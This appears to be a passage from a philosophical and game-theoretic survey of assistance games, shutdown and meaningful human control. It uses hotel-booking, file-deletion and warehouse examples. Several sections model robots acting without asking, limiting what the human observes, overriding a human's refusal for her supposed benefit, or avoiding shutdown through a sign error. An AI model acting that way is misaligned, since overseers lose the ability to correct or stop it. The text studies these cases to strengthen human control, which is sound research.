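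| Human sees | Robot sees A1 | Robot sees A2 | Robot sees A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

(The 1.5 corresponds to a 1 in the paper, with which acting alone in A3 only ties with always waiting. The small increase breaks the tie.)

The best policy for the robot depends on how many messages it can choose from:

- With no choice of message, it always waits. The human allows the act only if she sees B4, because in every other row the possible losses are too large. The expected payoff is 30/12 = 2.5.
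- With two messages, it uses one for A1 and the other for A2, since confusing these is expensive. In A3 it acts without asking. The payoff is 39.5/12, or about 3.29.
- With three messages, it reports exactly what it has seen and always waits. The payoff is 41.5/12, or about 3.46.

With two messages, the robot could still wait in A3 if it sent the message for A1. The human would then allow the act in B1 and B4, for a total of −1 + 10 = 9 across the A3 column. Acting at once gives −1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10 = 9.5, so the robot acts. It does so because it has no way to tell her that B3 is safe in this case.

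The advantage is only 0.04, since sharing a message and always waiting would give an expected payoff of 3.25. A designer who placed even a little value on the human's control would therefore prefer that the robot always wait. But a robot that only maximises the payoff gives up deference for any gain, however small. Making A3 more likely and adjusting the payoffs to match can make such a robot wait arbitrarily rarely with two messages, even though it always waits with one or three.

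Letting the human send messages can, just as surprisingly, make the robot wait more often. In another example from the longer version, the robot waits in 40% of cases instead of 20% when she can send one of two messages. Her message describes only part of what she has seen, so it doesn't let the robot take over.

All these examples were built to prove that such effects are possible. Garber and colleagues leave open how often these effects would arise in practice. The examples do show that more information for the human, or more communication, does not always strengthen her control.

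### Knowing what a question means

In the file example, the user can infer from the robot's decision to wait that the script is modern, but only if she knows the robot's policy. The operator in Tong's warehouse example does not make this kind of inference when the robot asks a question. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, so the grasp it has proposed would probably topple the stack. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. By her estimate, the grasp is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would allow it even if the robot asked.

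In Tong's model, the robot can ask about the proposal or carry it out, but cannot cancel it. It foresees that asking would lower the reward and achieve nothing, so it skips the question and topples the stack, even though both players want to prevent the accident. If the human understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. Over repeated rounds, the robot's questions and the outcomes she sees can raise her estimate of the probability of a hazard, and she would step in once it exceeded about 34%.

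Garber and colleagues also study a human who draws no conclusions from the robot's decision to wait. They consider this more realistic, partly because finding an optimal pair of policies can take an impractical amount of computation. The surprising effects on deference remain, and giving her more information can now make her worse off. In one example, the act is worth 1 in the first of three situations, −4 in the third, and either 2 or −3 in the second, depending on a fact that only the robot sees. If she can tell all three situations apart, she allows the act only in the first, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can recognise only the third, she allows the act in the other two. The robot then waits when the fact is favourable and otherwise switches itself off, which raises the expected payoff to 1/2.

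A robot that could choose what the human sees would therefore have a reason to show her less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes limit what she can observe in order to serve those goals best.

### Her choice and her reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons. In the file example, the user's reasons are simple, since she wants the files gone and her computer intact, but she and the robot each know a relevant fact that the other doesn't. If the robot always waits, they do the right thing in two of the four cases. If it runs legacy scripts immediately, they do so in three. If it waits and tells her which script it has, they do so in all four. A robot can therefore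 defer perfectly and still track poorly, because the user's decision can't respond to a fact she doesn't know.

Suppose Alice rejects a hotel room because it costs more than her employer will reimburse. This morning the employer raised the limit enough to cover the room, and Rob has read the announcement but Alice has not. Rob can obey her, or it can book the room and serve her reason for rejecting it, which was to avoid paying out of her own pocket.

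The case for booking is that Alice would want it if she knew what Rob knows. Her refusal depends on a false belief that she does not value for its own sake. The file example strengthens this case because the user could agree to the robot's policy in advance. On version 1.0, she expects a payoff of 1.5 from a robot that runs legacy scripts at once and 0 from one that always waits. On version 2.0, she expects 2 from either. Either way, she has no reason to object to the policy, even though the robot will sometimes run a script that she would have refused.

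The objection is that Rob is acting on an answer it imagines rather than the one she gave. It may know about the new limit but not about her sister's offer of a bed. If she refused for both reasons, she would still refuse if she knew about the new limit, and Rob would have overridden her. Rob can also explain away any refusal by supposing that she lacks some fact, just as the robot in the supervision game could attribute any unwelcome order to a mistake.

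Alice would also have trouble checking whether Rob knew better. Carey's robot with the sign error was just as sure that the risky path was good. In the file example, a user on version 1.0 benefits from the robot's policy only if fewer than three in eight of the scripts it identifies as legacy are actually modern. Otherwise the crashes outweigh the successful deletions. She cannot find out how reliable the robot is within a single round, and by the time her computer crashes it is too late to refuse. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in the model may not represent everything she cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise it may not be acting in her interest.

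*Human Control* describes both options as routes to control. A robot can follow a person's informed instructions, or it can know what she wants without being told. The second route needs less supervision but leaves her dependent on the robot's knowledge of her. The first depends on how well informed she is. If she knows little about what the robot will do, she can protect herself by always asking for shutdown, but with more information she can stay just as safe while stopping it less often.

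Rob can often avoid the conflict by telling Alice that the limit has gone up and asking again. If she now approves, Rob can book the room with her consent. If she still refuses, Rob has learned that she has another reason. Rob should normally do this rather than obey or book the room without telling her. The hard cases are those in which the robot has to act quickly or knows something too complicated to explain.

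In these cases, Nayebi's ranked rewards favour human control. They rank waiting highest, so the robot waits whatever either player knows, and extra information no longer has odd effects on deference. In the file example, waiting lowers the expected payoff from 1.75 to 1 if the robot cannot describe its script. If it can, it has a reason to do so truthfully, because that raises the payoff to 2 without reducing the higher-ranked rewards.

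## Whether preferences can stand in for reasons

In every model so far, Rob works only with Alice's preferences. Her employer's limit and her sister's offer affect Rob only because they change how much a booking is worth to her. This may be enough, because a machine can respond to a fact it never observes.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that predicts how well university applicants will do. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school, but not their race. In the example, race affects which school an applicant attends, the quality of the school affects the applicant's later grades, and gender affects neither. If an applicant had been of another race, and had gone to another school as a result, the best prediction would have been different. In the same way, the sister's offer can change the hotel's value to Alice, and so change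 her answer and what Rob does, even if Rob has never heard of the sister.

### Response incentives

Everitt and colleagues define this kind of dependence with diagrams whose arrows show what causes what. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. A policy responds to a variable if changing the variable and letting the effects spread along the arrows would change the decision in at least one circumstance. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

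A variable has a response incentive only if the agent can find out about it and use the information. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive, because the lecturer knows it and it affects attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot know about it in advance. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper are known but irrelevant, so neither they nor student illness has a response incentive.

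Everitt and colleagues mention in passing that a response incentive for a shutdown button may be desirable, but they do not analyse the off-switch game. In that game, the human answers only after the robot has decided whether to wait. No arrow leads from her preferences to this decision, so there is no response incentive on her preferences. Her preferences do affect whether the act goes ahead, but only because her answer takes effect directly.

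To find a response incentive, one has to add a second decision after her answer, as the diagram in *Human Control* does. Three versions of the robot from earlier examples would then behave as follows:

| Robot | If she approves | If she refuses | Response incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the booking is worth −40 to 60, and her answers are always right | Books | Cancels | Yes |
| Thinks it is worth −10 to 90, and 2% of her answers are wrong | Books | Books | No |
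| Has Carey's sign error | Continues | Continues | No, by its own formula |

All three have the same diagram, so the diagram shows only that a response incentive is possible. Whether there is one depends on the numbers.

The definition is also easy to satisfy, because the decision has to change in only one circumstance, just as a fire was enough to make the agoraphobic Fred weakly reactive. The response doesn't have to be appropriate either. Everitt and colleagues, for example, regard a response incentive for race as a sign of unfairness. In an assistance game, the response is appropriate because Rob changes its decision only when it expects Alice to benefit. The case for preferences therefore depends on whether her utility function captures what she has reason to want.

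### What she wants and what she has reason to want

Russell's proposal for beneficial machines has three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in full detail, and saying which life is better.

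Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system under human control has to track normative rather than motivating reasons. On the view he adopts, a motivating reason is a mental state and a normative reason is a fact. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it will not rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. She could also be right about the weather but wrong about whether rain is a reason to take an umbrella.

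Veluwenkamp starts with people whom theories of guidance control are meant to exclude, such as addicts and people under hypnosis. An addict has motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it. But she cannot act on her normative reasons, such as the better life she would have if she stopped. Responding to motivating reasons therefore cannot be what gives a person control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their tracking condition on one of these theories, so Veluwenkamp concludes that it must concern normative reasons too.

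The games can handle some of this. They distinguish what Alice chooses from what is good for her, so a noisily rational Alice can approve a bad booking. If Rob has seen a better forecast than Alida, it can infer that the umbrella is useless to her. Russell's films would also correct her mistake, since they would show her that the weather stays dry. Veluwenkamp notes that if reasons depend on the motivations a person would have under ideal conditions, as some philosophers hold, tracking would have to follow those motivations rather than her actual ones. Russell's account is close to this view.

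A mistake about what matters is harder for the games to correct. An addict might watch both films and still choose the drug. A robot that accepted her choice would supply the drug. To treat her choice as an error, the robot would need a standard that her behaviour does not provide. Kozlovski, however, describes a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. One explanation is that his right to decide is itself a normative reason, which the car would have to weigh along with the others.

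Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with his own conclusion. A reason is agent-neutral if anyone in the same circumstances would have it, and agent-relative if it depends on who the agent is. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, the reason is agent-relative, whereas if I should visit her because it would produce happiness, it is agent-neutral. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, a car that brakes for a pedestrian is responding to a reason that its driver, its designer and everyone else share, so tracking cannot show who controls the car or who is responsible for what it does.

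He considers three solutions. The first is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this denial conflicts with many moral theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons, but that gives up the support of the theories of responsibility. He prefers the third, which is to let tracking determine only what a system should respond to and leave the question of responsibility to the tracing condition.

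Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. The head of a research group has a reason to make time for her students that a passer-by lacks, because she is their supervisor. If her assistant tracks this reason, it tracks one of her own reasons. A utilitarian could object that the role only makes her the best person to provide a benefit that everyone has reason to want. In that case, her role shows who should answer for the assistant, which is close to the solution Veluwenkamp prefers. Baum and colleagues accept that their reply covers only systems that act for someone in a particular role.

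An assistance game with one human, Alice, avoids the question because θ is hers by assumption. This works only if θ describes what she wants. If designers redefined θ as whatever is really best, Alice would become just one source of evidence about it, and Rob could replace her with a better one.

### Two refusals of the same room

Even if preferences include everything that matters to a person, a yes or no reveals little about them. Suppose Alice and Dana both refuse a $250 room. Alice's employer refunds at most $200. Dana's employer refunds any price, but her sister has offered her a bed. Rob should then treat them differently:

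| What happens next | With Alice | With Dana |
|---|---|---|
| A similar room becomes available for $180 | Propose it | Stop looking |
| The employer agrees to refund $250 | Propose the first room again | Change nothing |
| The sister needs the bed after all | Change nothing | Propose the first room again |
| A trip to a city where neither has family | Look for rooms up to $200 | Propose a $250 room |

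If nothing changed and neither woman travelled again, Rob could treat them alike. The reason for a refusal matters when new circumstances remove one reason and leave the other in place.

Russell's broad definition of preferences provides a good reply. Alice would prefer the room to no room if her employer paid for it, and Dana would not. Wherever their reasons call for different bookings, their preferences differ too, so a complete description of their preferences would include the difference, but Rob has difficulty finding it. If he proposes the $180 room, the answer will distinguish Alice from Dana, but there may be many other possible explanations. If any combination of ten grounds for refusal may apply, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If all are equally likely, Rob needs at least ten yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. Alice could explain it in a sentence, which the general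 definition of an assistance game allows, although the off-switch game restricts her to yes or no.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no amount of behaviour would be enough. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment or a whim, following other people, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the AI. The choice looks the same in each case. This is true of a single choice, but further evidence often helps. A whim tends to pass, and a person who misunderstood may choose differently once someone explains the options. But no record of choices can establish whether a commitment is a good one, which is again the problem of normative reasons.

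Verdicts on single decisions can also miss a reason that applies only to a series of them. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Each week it declines some meetings, always for a sensible reason, such as a full slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them. The head of the group cares a great deal about mentoring and would object to the pattern, though not to any single refusal.

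Suppose, with invented numbers, that declining n student meetings in a week is worth n − n²/5 to her. One refusal is worth 0.8, so if the secretary asked about each meeting as though it were the only one, she would approve every refusal. Ten refusals would be worth 10 − 20 = −10. If she could see the running total, she would stop approving after the third.

Baum and colleagues propose that she state her reasons in advance, in what they call a normative agenda. It contains the purposes of the work, limits on what the agent may do, considerations it should weigh, and when it must ask her. She later inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. Human employees pick up much of this from training and conversation, which an AI agent may not do reliably. The proposal suits reasons like mentoring, which are distal and hard to see in any one decision. But it is a philosophical account,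 not a tested system, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda provides no oversight unless some mechanism makes the agent's behaviour change when the agenda does.

### Orders as evidence and orders as reasons

In the supervision game, an order changes Rob's beliefs about what Alice prefers, and Rob then does whatever looks best. People often treat orders differently. Suppose Alice tells Rob, "You may well be right that the central hotel would suit me better, but book the quiet one anyway." This gives Rob little evidence that the quiet hotel is better, but most people would still say that Rob now has a strong reason to book it.

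The obedience condition in *Human Control* separates preferences from reasons, because it also covers requests that the human's preferences did not cause. If the robot in the off-switch game knew where such a request came from, it would treat the request as no more evidence of those preferences than lightning striking the switch.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gives an account of how an order can be a reason. He describes two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. The arbitrator should decide on the basis of the reasons that already apply to them. Her decision then replaces those reasons, so neither party should weigh it against them. Raz calls the decision a pre-emptive reason. In his view, the normal way to justify someone's authority is to show that people act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than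 by relying on their own judgement.

This justification resembles the incentive to defer, since both depend on whether following the human gives better results. The difference is that Rob reconsiders each order and Raz's parties do not. Suppose Alice is right about which of two hotels suits her 90% of the time, and Rob's own estimate is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, and each hotel is equally likely to be the better one. When they disagree, the probability that Alice is right is

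0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

Rob therefore obeys her, and reconsidering does no harm. But if Rob wrongly thinks its own estimate is right 95% of the time, it puts this probability at 32% and overrides her whenever they disagree, so it books the right hotel 80% of the time instead of 90%. If it had treated her order as pre-emptive, its overconfidence would have made no difference. But such an overconfident Rob would wrongly conclude from applying Raz's test to itself that it did not need her guidance, so someone else, such as the designer, has to decide that her orders are binding.

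On this account, Alice's authority would also end if Rob really became the better judge. In a later article, *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz limits authority to matters in which deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A Rob that overrides Alice for her own good is in effect claiming authority over her. Raz's condition would rule this out for decisions such as whom to marry, however good Rob's judgement was, but less clearly for the choice of a hotel room.

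A defender of assistance games can answer that wanting to make one's own decisions is also a preference, so Rob should include it in Alice's utility. In the example where 2% of answers were wrong, deferring lowered her expected utility by 0.32. If having her decision respected is worth 0.5 to her, Rob defers. This is an improvement, but it treats her right to decide as one more quantity to weigh. If the value of the booking were ten times as large, the loss from deferring would be 3.2 and Rob would override her. Rob would also have to estimate the 0.5 from her behaviour, so telling Rob that the decision was hers would not be enough to make him defer.

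*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* goes further, arguing that a robot won't reliably follow shutdown orders if the value of being shut down is a fixed number added to the value of the task. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10. If shutdown is worth less than 10, the robot would rather continue even when told to stop, and if it is worth more, the robot would rather stop even when told to continue. The paper therefore makes the preference for shutdown depend on the instruction and ranks it above the task.

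The order then works as a reason and not only as evidence. But the ranking is stricter than Raz's account, in which the parties may ignore an arbitrator who was drunk or had taken a bribe. This strictness is probably worthwhile for an off switch, because a robot that could recognise exceptions could also see them where there are none. For everyday orders about hotels, it would remove much of the benefit of an assistant that notices mistakes.

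### When neither option is better

A utility function ranks one of any two options higher or ranks them as equal, but people may not have such a complete ranking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* examines this with a robot that is learning how much butter, on a scale from 1 to 9, a person likes in her risotto. She first sends the robot a list of comparisons, for example that 6.5 is better than 3.5. The robot uses the list to narrow down many possible taste curves, then finds a new recipe. It can make the new recipe, make the best one she already knows, or let her choose.

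With 30 comparisons, the robot's best estimate ranks the recipes as she does, but it does not match her utility exactly. Comparisons of this kind show which recipe is better but not by how much. Two people with the same ranking could differ greatly in how much they would dislike a bad risotto. Whether the robot should defer to a doubtful answer depends on the size of the possible gains and losses, and it has to get these sizes from its prior or from an assumption about how a person's errors depend on them.

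The paper models incomparable options in two ways. In one, the human has a single utility function but cannot detect small differences. Suppose the new recipe is worth 5.5 to her, the old one is worth 5, and she cannot tell apart recipes whose values differ by 1 or less. If the robot lets her choose, she picks both, and the model assigns this result a pair of values, each reduced by a small penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, the values are 5.3 and 4.8. A robot that knew her tastes would make the new recipe without asking, because 5.5 is higher than both values.

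An uncertain robot compares expected values in the same way, and the paper considers two rules for doing so. A cautious robot lets her choose only if the lower value is at least as good as the best it could do alone, while a lenient robot requires this only of the higher value. Her control can therefore depend on which rule the designer picks, and her preferences don't determine that choice.

The other model gives Alice several utility functions, and one option is better than another only if it scores higher on all of them. If one hotel scores 8 for quiet and 3 for location, and another scores 4 and 7, neither is better overall. The paper proves that, with a rational human and an uncertain robot, no other move is better than deferring to the human. But booking one of the hotels may be no worse than deferring, so the robot may ask Alice but does not have to. With a single utility function,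 the robot had a positive reason to ask.

If Rob makes Alice choose between these hotels, her answer may change with the weight she gives to quiet that day, and Rob may take the changes for mistakes. The paper on incomplete preferences recommends letting people answer that they cannot compare two options. The usual training of language models does not allow this answer, because it asks people to pick the better of two responses. In a simulation, a program learned two hidden utility functions, except for the size of the differences, from 100 choices among 60 options that allowed this answer. This suggests that assistants could learn from incomplete preferences, although the program knew in advance that there were two functions.

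Spizzirri doubts that using several utility functions solves the problem. He draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, a person has no single utility function, and there are no correct weights for combining several. A robot with several functions still has to act, and Spizzirri sees only three ways for it to choose: use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. He thinks the last is impractical on a large scale.

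Kozlovski argues that reasons often fail to settle a choice, and that current accounts of tracking do not deal with such cases. He uses Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the choice, and it usually would not. Tracking only normative reasons does not help, because those reasons do not settle the choice either.

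Philosophers disagree about what a person should do then. Some think the comparison is vague and that she can choose a more precise standard. Ruth Chang thinks she can commit herself to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. If Chang is right, there is no preference for Rob to discover before the person commits. Even if Rob had learned everything about her, it would still have a reason to leave the decision to her. This would partly answer Yudkowsky's worry that a machine stops deferring once it has nothing left to learn. But the standard games cannot represent this reason, because in them Rob asks only to learn about a θ that already exists.

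The practical problem is smaller than Spizzirri suggests. When two hotel rooms are both acceptable and neither is better, Rob can pick one without wronging Alice. Choices like the one between law and music are rare enough that Rob can ask Alice about each without burdening her much. But Rob needs a way to tell which choices Alice would want to make herself, and an assistant that had only booked her hotels would have little evidence about that.
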